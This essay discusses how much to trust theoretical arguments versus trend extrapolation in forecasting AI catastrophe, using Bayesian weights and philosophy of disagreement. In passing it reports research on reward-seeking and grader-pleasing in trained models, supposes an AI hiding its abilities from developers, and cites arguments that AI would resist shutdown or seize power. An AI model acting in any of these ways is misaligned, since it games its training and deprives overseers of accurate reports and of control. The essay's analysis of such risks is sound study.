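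On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research predicted that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader wants. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework they introduced to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes the framework.

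If 10,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, training has 1,000 chances to strengthen a habit that earns reward in only one kind. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has only ten chances. Working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 attempts in either case, so adding variety weakens narrow habits without weakening this one.

Before the framework, *Physics of RL* had already used a toy model to propose that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough diversity makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

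Theory and experiment are more closely connected here than in most of the debate. The prediction comes from a general argument about optimization, but it concerns existing systems and uses terms exact enough to measure. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. Apollo Research presents such measurements as common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that have dominated discussion of how traits spread. People who extrapolate from trends can also use the measurements as a reason to expect a trend in reward-seeking to continue or stop when developers change the training.

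The framework might explain why reward-seeking grew in o3 and not in Olmo 3, if o3's training was more varied, but that explanation would come after the fact. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computing but different amounts of variety, then repeat the experiment with the invented documents. If the theory is right, the copies with more varied training should side with the grader more often.

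Some theorists fear things that no such experiment can test. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) describes a main threat model, unchanged since 2019, that concerns a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. Byrnes thinks this algorithm is different from today's language models and more powerful. Because of this difference, the behavior of current models, whether helpfulness or misconduct, is weak evidence about whether the threat is real.

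## When a preference for one method is a defensible prior

People can't tell from past forecasts alone how much to trust theory or extrapolation about AI catastrophe, so they have to start with some degree of trust in each. That starting point can matter more than the evidence they see afterwards.

### Trust in a method as a weight

Suppose a person gives probability w to theory being the better guide to AI catastrophe, and 1 − w to extrapolation being the better guide. Their overall credence is a weighted average:

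credence = w × (theory's estimate) + (1 − w) × (extrapolation's estimate)

If theory's estimate is 60% and extrapolation's is 1%, a person who gives theory a weight of w = 0.5 has a credence of 30.5%, and a person who gives it w = 0.1 has a credence of 6.9%. Even the second person's credence comes mostly from theory, which contributes 6 of the 6.9 percentage points.

Now suppose evaluators catch an AI hiding one of its abilities from its developers. Theory had given this event a probability of 50%, and extrapolation had given it 10%. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on theory is

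w × 50% / (w × 50% + (1 − w) × 10%)

A weight of 0.1 rises to 0.36, which raises the credence to about 22%. A weight of 0.001 rises only to 0.005, which leaves the credence at about 1.3%.

| Starting weight on theory | Credence at the start | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 22% | 4.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.06% | 1.3% | 1.03% |

All three people update on the evidence by the same rule, but the third would need five independent events of this kind before trusting theory more than extrapolation. If the world gets only two or three warnings, this prior is almost the same in practice as a refusal to learn. A person who starts with w = 0.999 has the opposite problem, and would trust extrapolation more only after the event had failed to happen on 12 separate occasions.

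Theory and extrapolation share assumptions, but the formula treats them as separate methods, exactly one of which is right. Anyone who extends a trend needs some theory of why it will continue, and theorists adjust their arguments when they see what current models do. A discovery could therefore change both estimates at once, whereas the formula holds them fixed and changes only the weight.

There may also be a better method that nobody has thought of. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a similar average over theories of consciousness and warns that it assumes the list of theories is complete. The researchers considered reserving some credence for an unknown theory but decided against it. Reserving some for an unknown method here would turn the answer into a range. With a weight of 0.4 on theory, 0.4 on extrapolation and 0.2 on an unknown method, the credence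 could be from 24.4% to 44.4%.

### Whether the evidence dictates one weight

Two people who have read the same papers and seen the same test results might still choose weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Philosophers disagree about whether both could be rational. Roger White defended the uniqueness thesis in 2005, which is the view that any body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to a given claim. Permissivists think the evidence sometimes allows more than one.

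*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends permissivism, starting with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to assume that some of them must be irrational. A defender of uniqueness can reply that no two people have exactly the same evidence, since each has had a different life. Schoenfield answers that the relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers that all palaeontologists can read. If stray knowledge, such as the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, also counted, nobody could tell which of two people knew more about dinosaurs.

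Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires too much precision. It implies that there is an exact number of observed black ravens, perhaps 28, that makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while one fewer does not. General principles of good reasoning don't seem to determine such a number, or an exact value of w.

White's best-known argument against permissivism uses a thought experiment with two pills, one that makes a person believe a claim and one that makes them disbelieve it.

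1. If permissivism is true, the same evidence can make it rational either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it.
2. If both responses are equally rational, examining the evidence is no more likely to lead to the truth than taking one of the pills at random.
3. Examining the evidence is more likely to lead to the truth.
4. Therefore permissivism is false.

Schoenfield rejects step 2. On this version of permissivism, what a person should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, meaning their way of weighing evidence (for a Bayesian, their priors). People expect their own standards to lead them to the truth more often than other standards would. A random pill might give them a belief that conflicts with those standards, or replace the standards with ones they now trust less. Either way, they have a reason to examine the evidence instead.

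White and others also argue that the same evidence can't support both a claim and its opposite. Schoenfield replies that evidence supports only one of the two under any one set of standards, but that more than one set can be reasonable.

Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that Schoenfield's appeal to standards fails to remove the arbitrariness, and proposes a different version of that appeal. The worry is serious for the dispute about AI because a person with w = 0.001 also expects their own standards to lead to the truth, so that expectation can't be what makes a weight reasonable.

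If uniqueness is true, at least one of the people with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 has made a mistake, but the thesis doesn't identify which. Permissivism allows both to be rational, but it doesn't imply that every weight is. In a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggested that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. For AI risk, the practical question is how wide the range of reasonable weights is. Even defenders of uniqueness have to tolerate a range if they admit that people can't locate the one right weight precisely.

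### Treating the preference as a policy

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered another way to think about such preferences in his 2002 book *The Empirical Stance*. Empiricists hold that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. But experience can't establish that claim, so someone who believes it seems to break their own rule. Van Fraassen therefore treated empiricism as a stance instead of a belief. *What Is a Stance* interprets the stance as a policy about what to count as well supported. It also points out that an empiricist could instead keep believing the claim while admitting that reason doesn't require it.

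Someone who says AI forecasts should rely only on observed trends faces the same difficulty, because no trend establishes that rule. They can avoid this difficulty by presenting the rule as a policy.

*Resolving Debates about Scientific Realism* (Chakravartty 2023) develops this idea for disputes about how much of science to believe. An epistemic stance is a collection of attitudes, values, aims and policies for assessing evidence. It affects how much risk of error a person will accept to hold a belief. Given the same fossils, one person may conclude that certain dinosaurs had lips, while another stays agnostic. Chakravartty holds that conflicting stances can both be rational as long as each is consistent and coherent.

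The philosopher Christopher Pincock objects that a person who accepts this has no reason to favour their own stance, because reason doesn't oblige them to adopt it. Chakravartty replies that a choice can be rational without being obligatory. Other critics say that the coherence test is too weak to exclude creationism or Scientology. Chakravartty suspects that many such stances would fail it, for instance because their holders claim to respect evidence but set it aside whenever it threatens a religious doctrine. If some did pass, calling one's own stance the only rational one wouldn't persuade anybody.

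The comparison with AI risk only partly works. A cautious scientist can leave the question of dinosaur lips open for decades, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI has to act on some view of the danger. A credence of 1% is also a definite forecast, not agnosticism. Someone who calls their distrust of theory a policy still has to defend the forecasts it produces, and people can compare policies by the accuracy of their forecasts.

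That comparison can be circular, however. An extrapolator might argue that extending trends will keep working because it has worked well so far, but that is itself an extrapolation. A theorist might answer that trends fail once a system becomes capable enough to deceive its makers, but that is a theoretical argument. Schoenfield thinks everyone is in this position, because nobody can justify all their standards without relying on some of them.

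Evidence that a method is reliable is weak when it comes from the method itself. Suppose a reliable method would always pass its own test and an unreliable one would pass 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method is reliable by only about 1.05, whereas a failure shows that it is unreliable. Steinhardt's argument that trends in AI increasingly break is therefore useful, because it uses extrapolation to cast doubt on extrapolation. Theorists face a comparable problem if their theory of rational agents requires them to update on evidence and they refuse to count any observation against the theory.

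### The case for trusting a theory before testing it

Physicists have argued over the same issue because many of them trust string theory, a proposed theory of all the fundamental forces, even though it has gone for decades without a direct test. Dawid's *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) identifies three arguments that can make such trust reasonable.

- No alternatives: scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the problem and haven't found one.
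- Unexpected explanation: the theory also explains things that nobody designed it to explain.
- Track record: earlier theories in the field that met the same conditions usually turned out to be correct.

Dawid claims that the three arguments can confirm a theory in the Bayesian sense, which means raising its probability by any amount, not proving it. They do so indirectly. For example, a long, unsuccessful search for rivals is evidence that few exist, which makes the known theory more likely to be right.

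For example, suppose a problem has either one possible solution or ten, with equal probability, and scientists know of one. If all the possible solutions are equally likely to be correct, theirs has a 55% chance of being correct (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1). They then search for years and find no other. This was certain if there was only one solution, but had a 20% chance if there were ten. The probability that there is only one rises to 83%, and the probability that theirs is correct rises to 85%.

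Dawid excludes arguments from a theory's beauty or a scientist's gut feeling, because they are vague and no observation connects them to the theory being correct. He also says that none of the three arguments is significant alone, and that people have to learn by observation how far to trust them. In this respect they resemble other people's testimony, which can be very reliable but which we learn to trust by checking it.

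The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks this gives untested theories too much credit. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he points out that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. Supporters of string theory and of a rival, loop quantum gravity, each call their own theory the only game in town because they start from different assumptions. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) deals with a related weakness, that scientists may have failed to think of the right alternative, and repeats Dawid's requirement that at least two of the three arguments work together. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues for deliberately developing more rival theories. That would also make the search more informative, since failing to find a rival means little if few people have looked.

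Critics have questioned the track record too. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls general relativity an awkward precedent for trusting a theory early, because Einstein was checking his work against Mercury's orbit as he developed it. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines naturalness, the principle that a good physical theory shouldn't need implausibly precise adjustments to its constants. It accepts that the principle has a record of success, but argues that this record supports only the part that already had a sound basis, not the part in dispute.

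The theory of idealized agents does worse on Dawid's criteria than string theory. Thornley found an alternative to expected utility maximization once he looked for one, which weakens the claim that capable agents must take that form. Wentworth's idea about the chemistry of cells would be an unexpected explanation if experiments supported it, but he knew of none that had tested it. The field's track record is short, although Cotra and Carlsmith described reward-seeking before researchers measured it. As with naturalness, the success of expected utility theory in economics may not support its use on trained neural networks.

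Dawid's argument therefore supports setting w above 0.001, but gives little support for a value as high as 0.9. Rovelli's objection is also compatible with a moderate weight, since he mainly wants to keep speculative theories separate from the established ones that people trust with their lives. A theoretical argument for danger can justify precautions without being established, because a 10% chance that it is correct may be enough.

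### The case for distrusting long arguments about the future

Extrapolators can point to many confident arguments about the future that failed. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population multiplies while the food supply can only grow by steady additions, so food shortages would always limit population. The world's population has since grown from about one billion to more than eight billion, and people on average eat better. Malthus's conclusion followed from his premises, but the food supply grew faster than he assumed it could.

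String theory is a recent example from a much more rigorous field. Rovelli lists false predictions by its supporters, including that CERN's collider would produce microscopic black holes and reveal new particles. The theory was flexible enough to survive each failure. One prominent string theorist still put the probability that it is correct at 98.5%. Rovelli contrasts this with medicine, which he thinks succeeded largely because doctors began to check statistically whether their remedies worked instead of trusting the arguments for them.

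Long arguments are especially vulnerable to small errors in confidence. If each of five steps has a probability of 70% rather than an estimated 90%, the chance that all five hold is 17% rather than 59%. The error may go unnoticed because each step still looks more likely than not.

A list of famous failures can't show how often theoretical forecasts fail, and some have done well. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 °C. The usual central estimate today is about 3 °C, so he got the direction right but overestimated the size by a factor of about two. He also thought the doubling would take thousands of years. His reasoning about the warming was short and used measurements of how gases absorb heat, while his date depended on what people would do. Some arguments about AI agents conclude that a system has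 a reason to avoid being switched off, and these are closer in length to his argument about warming. Those that conclude that everyone will die are longer, more like Malthus's.

However, distrusting the argument for danger doesn't by itself support a credence of 1%. If a long argument fails, its conclusion returns to its prior probability, which depends on the choice of reference class. Someone who reaches 1% by comparing AI with earlier technologies assumes that the comparison holds for systems more capable than people. That assumption may be correct, but it also needs a defence.

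### How far from an even split

Steinhardt recommended a nearly even split between empiricism and philosophy, but his view is permissive within limits. He considered 70–30 reasonable in either direction, but not 5–95, nor the 95–5 split he thought was typical of machine-learning researchers.

He was describing how to think, not giving the probability that a method is right, so his percentages are only a rough guide to w. With the estimates of 60% and 1%, the mixtures he accepts give credences from 18.7% to 42.3%, a little over a twofold range. The two he rejects give about 4% and 57%. A person who starts at 4% can still learn quickly, since the single event described earlier would raise their credence to about 13%. So a weight of 0.05 isn't dogmatic in the way that 0.001 is, and ruling it out requires a further argument, such as Steinhardt's evidence that AI systems have changed in kind.

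In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith offers a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right weight. He observes that many people become worried about AI only when they see an impressive new model, even if they had expected such a model to arrive. Their earlier estimate of the risk should already have reflected that expectation. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be frighteningly capable, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall probability should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because nothing alarming has happened yet, they are inconsistent.

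Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that suitably advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these implied about 92% confidence that catastrophe would be avoided even if such systems were built. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

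The rule allows people to think their credence will probably rise. Carlsmith gives the example of a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. This is consistent because their estimate will fall to zero if they do see one. A skeptic who expects superhuman AI but thinks it will probably be safe could likewise expect to become slightly more worried for a time. But if the skeptic jumps to 50% on seeing exactly the AI they had predicted, their earlier estimate was too low.

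Expecting to be afraid later isn't always a reason to raise an estimate of risk now. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will feel in danger once the plane takes off, but this shouldn't change how likely they think a crash is. Whether alarm about AI resembles this phobia is a matter of judgement, and Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He applies the same rule to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, so someone at 99.99% must think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

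The test can show that a person gives theory more weight than they have admitted. Take the skeptic with w = 0.001, whose overall credence is 1.06% and who thinks there is a 10% chance that evaluators will catch an AI hiding its abilities. The skeptic might say that such a discovery would raise their credence to 20%. But that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 20% = 2% to their present credence, which is more than 1.06%. Either they trust theory more than they thought, or they should expect such a discovery to barely change their credence.

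## When the preference is an unexamined commitment

People may not know how much they trust theory, or why. The philosopher and psychologist William James thought this was normal among philosophers. In his 1907 book *Pragmatism*, he called the history of philosophy largely a "clash of human temperaments". He claimed that temperament biases philosophers more than their arguments do, and that they hide it because nobody accepts temperament as a reason.

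James divided philosophers into the tender-minded, who go by principles, and the tough-minded, who go by facts. He expected the tender-minded to be rationalists, who think reason can provide knowledge that observation can't, and to be optimistic, religious and inclined to believe in free will. He expected the tough-minded to be pessimistic, irreligious and fatalistic empiricists. This is a common-cause hypothesis about philosophy. His two types resemble people who trust theory and people who trust extrapolation.

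### How well temperament predicts philosophers' views

James's claim requires that philosophers' views cluster and that temperament predicts the clusters. David Bourget and David Chalmers looked for clusters in 2009 by asking 931 philosophers 30 questions. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, they asked 1,785 philosophers 100 questions. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson asked 314 philosophers, most of them professors, the 30 questions from 2009 and also measured their personality, well-being and interest in numbers.

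| Belief or trait | Belief | Correlation in 2009 | Correlation in 2021 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalism, roughly that philosophy should follow science | The mind is physical | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| God exists | The mind is not physical | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Rationalism | Naturalism is false | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| God exists | People have free will that is incompatible with determinism | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Low satisfaction with life | People have no free will | – | 0.24 |
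| Interest in numbers | The right act is the one with the best consequences | – | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | Anti-naturalist cluster | – | 0.07 |
| Conscientiousness | Anti-naturalist cluster | – | 0.06 |

The anti-naturalist cluster combines six views, including belief in God, a nonphysical mind and this kind of free will. The views in the top half of the table cluster clearly, although some of them have related content. For example, people usually think of God as a mind without a body.

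Personality barely predicts the cluster. In the earlier hypothetical group, where two temperaments explained all the correlations, a questionnaire that put only 80% of people in the correct half would still have a correlation of 0.36 with each answer. Agreeableness and conscientiousness have much weaker correlations than that. Anti-naturalist views also had almost no correlation with life satisfaction (−0.03), although James's account of the tender-minded suggests that anti-naturalists would be happier.

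Yaden and Anderson conclude that James went too far, though they think some psychological factors probably play a role. Their study could have missed modest effects, because it measured each personality trait with only two questions and a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to be significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* did find that less reflective philosophers were more likely to believe in God, even after controlling for education and other factors.

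The survey also didn't measure whether philosophers go by principles or by facts when they reason. The closest item was rationalism, which predicted other views much better than personality did. But rationalism is itself a philosophical position, so this could be one belief supporting another. A standard personality test therefore probably won't reveal who trusts theory in the dispute about AI. Some reviewers of the eight-week project guessed that concerned people would score higher on openness to experience, but among these philosophers openness didn't significantly predict any view after the correction.

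### When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Suppose temperament or training did explain why someone trusts theory about AI. One might then argue as follows.

1. This person trusts theory because of their temperament or training.
2. Their temperament or training has no bearing on whether theory is the better guide to AI.
3. Therefore they should be less confident that it is.

The same argument applies to people who trust extrapolation. As it stands, it would count against everyone's beliefs, because they all depend partly on where people grew up and whom they met. It needs the further premise that these influences made a mistake more likely.

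The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a case of this kind. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard graduates mostly rejected it. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

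Finding the cause of a belief doesn't always undermine it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. The cause of Cohen's belief doesn't justify it, but White argues that the real source of worry is disagreement. Intelligent people at Harvard with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion, which would be troubling whatever had caused Cohen's view.

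Vavova (2016) replies in *Irrelevant Influences* that the worry can arise without disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would have a reason to doubt the belief. In Vavova's view, disagreement and irrelevant influences are both worrying when they are evidence of error.

Vavova illustrates this with an imaginary experiment on pet therapy. You watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill patients. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video led half the participants to misread the data, but not whether you were one of them. It would be irrational to reply that you must not have seen the hidden images because pet therapy does work. If people who saw the ordinary video judge such data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw the hidden images only 50%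 of the time, your confidence should fall to 70%. The experimenters can stay confident, because they have no particular reason to suspect that they saw the hidden images.

Vavova draws from such cases the principle that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the arguments for it. Even if the evidence allows more than one reasonable view, you might learn that an influence made you break your own standards.

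Under this principle, Cohen should worry if he thinks the two universities were equally good places to learn philosophy. Their graduates disagree, so at least one university misled its students, and he has no independent reason to think it was Harvard. But he could keep his view if he had learned, say, that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that students believed whatever they said, while Oxford's were dull.

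A student interested in AI risk could face the same problem. Suppose she picks a summer course in forecasting over one in AI safety theory because of the weather, expecting to learn equally well at either, and becomes skeptical during the course. She then finds that most graduates of her course are skeptical and most graduates of the other are concerned, although both courses assigned the same reading on AI. By Vavova's principle, she should become less confident.

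She might answer that her course scored every prediction against what happened, while the other course had no such check. That is a good independent reason, but only for the kinds of question her teachers could score. Superforecasters are in a similar position because most of their record is on short-run political questions. A theorist trained in mathematics learned from colleagues who catch invalid proofs, but those colleagues couldn't check whether the axioms describe a trained neural network. In both cases, training is a reason to trust part of the person's work.

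Many people will be unsure whether their training misled them. Yarandi argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that in such cases, learning about the influence doesn't justify giving up the belief but is a reason to investigate further. The student could take the other course too.

### Judging the reliability of someone who disagrees about everything

Disagreement is hardest to learn from when people disagree on many linked questions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) begins with a simpler case, in which you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge of horse races, disagree about which horse won. Elga says you should think each of you is equally likely to be right. If you were instead 70% confident in your own verdict every time, then after 100 disagreements you would believe you had been right in about 70 of them. You would conclude that you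 were the better judge without having checked a single result.

David Christensen, another philosopher, defends a more general rule. When you assess whether someone who disagrees with you is reliable, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own view of the disputed question. Otherwise you could dismiss any critic on the grounds that their answer is wrong.

This independence principle allows you to treat some answers as less plausible than others. In an example of Christensen's, you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner, and your friend says $280. You can trust your own answer because you knew beforehand that an absurd answer is usually a mistake. Elga adds that you lose this advantage if your friend finds your answer just as absurd and each of you has been wrong about equally often in such cases. Concerned and skeptical people often find each other's credences absurd,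 so they can't tell who is right from this reaction alone.

But people seldom disagree about just one question. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, so she has reason to think Beth is a poor judge of abortion. The obvious objection is that Ann should set aside her views on those issues too.

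Elga answers that this would require Ann to set aside too much of her moral and political outlook, including her views on what makes someone good at moral reasoning. Without those views, there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. She might still consider Beth good at mathematics, but she couldn't decide whether mathematical ability matters to ethics. So neither woman could judge the other's reliability neutrally, and the principle no longer requires Ann to give up her view.

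Vavova's principle has a similar limit. If everything Cohen believed rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction, setting it aside would leave him nothing with which to assess his reliability, so the principle would give him no reason to revise. A stricter rule requiring positive independent evidence of reliability for every belief would lead to general skepticism.

The dispute about AI lies between the horse race and Ann and Beth's argument. Suppose a concerned person wants to know how reliable a skeptic is on whether AI will have goals of its own. If she sets aside only that question, she can still judge the skeptic less reliable for seeming wrong about takeoff, generalisation and warning signs. If she also sets aside those questions and her trust in theory, she loses much of her basis for judging who is good at forecasting AI. A record of accurate short-run forecasts won't settle who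 is good at it, because the two sides can disagree about whether such a record shows who will be right about superintelligence.

Still, concerned and skeptical people share far more than Ann and Beth do. They accept the same mathematics, mostly trust the same experiments, and can agree on how to score a prediction. Elga says that when disagreement is less deep, people should give each other's views significant weight. The objection that independence asks people to set aside too much is therefore strong if they must forget everything they think about AI, but weak if they only have to set aside their preferred method for a moment and consider how well it has worked elsewhere.

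Elga's account also carries a risk, because it allows people to defer mostly to those who already agree with them on related questions, much as the skeptics in the eight-week project did. Elga replies that people should always consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show, because even people with similar outlooks disagree on some questions.

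### Why five answers may be one piece of evidence

A preference for one method also affects how much people can conclude from their opponents' mistakes. Suppose a concerned person thinks a skeptic is wrong on four cruxes. Suppose also that a good judge would get each crux wrong 20% of the time and a poor judge 60%. Each mistake triples the odds that the skeptic is a poor judge. If the mistakes are independent, four of them multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, so someone who started at even odds would end up about 99% sure.

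But if the skeptic derived all four answers from one decision to trust base rates, the four mistakes are closer to one. The odds that the skeptic is a poor judge then rise only threefold, to a probability of 75%. Skeptics can also count one difference in method four times when they judge theorists, and either side can easily conclude from this error that the other isn't worth listening to.

People can also double count evidence for their own side. If someone applies a theory of idealized agents to five questions and gets five alarming answers, the answers will fit together well because they all came from the same theory, so they don't count as five confirmations of it. Similarly, a thermometer that reads five degrees too high will make every room in a house seem warmer than it is, and the agreement between its readings doesn't show that it works.

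Learning whether one answer from a method is right should also change confidence in the method's other answers to some extent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that their method is reliable. If it is, each answer has a 90% chance of being right, and if it isn't, each has a 50% chance. Their confidence in each answer is therefore 70%. If one answer turns out to be wrong, the chance that the method is reliable falls to 17%, and their confidence in each of the others should fall to 57%. A person who admits the mistake but stays 70% sure of the others is selectively treating the answers as independent.

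The same applies to counting how many people hold a view. Elga accepts that if 99 people whom you consider as reliable as yourself have each judged a question independently, their majority opinion should outweigh yours. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if all 99 rely on one method with a 60% chance of being right, their unanimous verdict also has only a 60% chance. Surveys of forecasters or of AI safety researchers therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would.

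Real confirmation has to come from sources that could have failed separately. The experiment with o3 supports the claim that training can produce reward-seeking, and a person could accept its result without trusting Bostrom's argument about idealized agents. A trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is evidence about timing, and it could also have been different whatever theorists believed. Someone who bases several of their positions on separate evidence like this has more reason for confidence than someone who derived them all from a single view of intelligent agents or of technology.

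### Three tests of a commitment

Asking people whether they have examined their preference for a method won't reveal much, because they tend to offer arguments for their views and not to mention temperament. Looking at how they apply the preference is more useful.

One test is whether a person trusts the same form of argument on other topics, or when it leads to an unwelcome conclusion. For example, a theorist could consider the argument that a superintelligence would trade with people instead of fighting them, because a capable agent avoids waste and war is wasteful. Most theorists would quickly object that trade is attractive only if people have something to offer, and that a war against a much weaker opponent might waste little. These objections are good, but a theorist who finds them within a minute should spend at least as long looking for similar gaps in the argument that AI will seize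 power.

An extrapolator can run the test by considering a different trend. People who expect society to control AI because it has controlled earlier technologies are relying on the past. If they dismiss the growth in AI's abilities because trends can't be trusted, they need to explain why one record is a better guide than the other. They might have a good explanation, for instance that the record of technology is much longer and includes many more cases, but it shouldn't depend on which record is more reassuring.

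Both sides have a mixed record on this test. Yudkowsky uses expected utility to explain everyday behaviour as well as AI, so he doesn't trust it only when it supports one alarming conclusion. The skeptic who had distrusted thought experiments since college also seems to apply one standard widely. But the podcast guests often combined a favourable precedent with a favourable theory. That can be reasonable, since different questions call for different methods, but it makes it harder to tell whether the guests chose methods for their reliability or their conclusions.

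A second test is whether people can say in advance what would lower their trust in their method. Wentworth did so for expected utility theory when he said that purposeless waste in a cell's chemistry would count heavily against it. But few of the cruxes in the eight-week project tested a method directly, and a person can change their mind about the risk while trusting theory or base rates as much as before.

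A useful answer names something that has a real chance of happening while there is still time to act. Trait Selection Decomposition predicts that more varied training should make models seek reward, so a theorist could agree to put less weight on theory if it repeatedly failed to do so. An extrapolator could agree to put less weight on current behaviour if newer models went back to attacking outsiders in a test they couldn't tell from ordinary work. Someone who would reconsider only after a catastrophe, or after a superintelligence had been running safely for decades, has not given a useful answer.

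The third test is whether people can state the other side's case in a way its supporters would accept. The participants in the eight-week project mostly could, though the skeptics left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. People do worse when they argue in public. Theorists have an easy target in the spokesperson from Yudkowsky's parable, as do skeptics who reply only to the paperclip maximizer. The test is better at exposing an unexamined commitment than at confirming an examined one, because people can learn to recite an argument without letting it affect what they believe.

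Failing a test doesn't make someone's method wrong. A person who has never questioned their trust in base rates may still be right about AI, just as Cohen may have been right about the analytic/synthetic distinction. But they can't cite the strength of their conviction as evidence, and they should expect to learn something from checking. A simple way to check is to write down, before the next round of safety tests, which results would count against their method and by how much.
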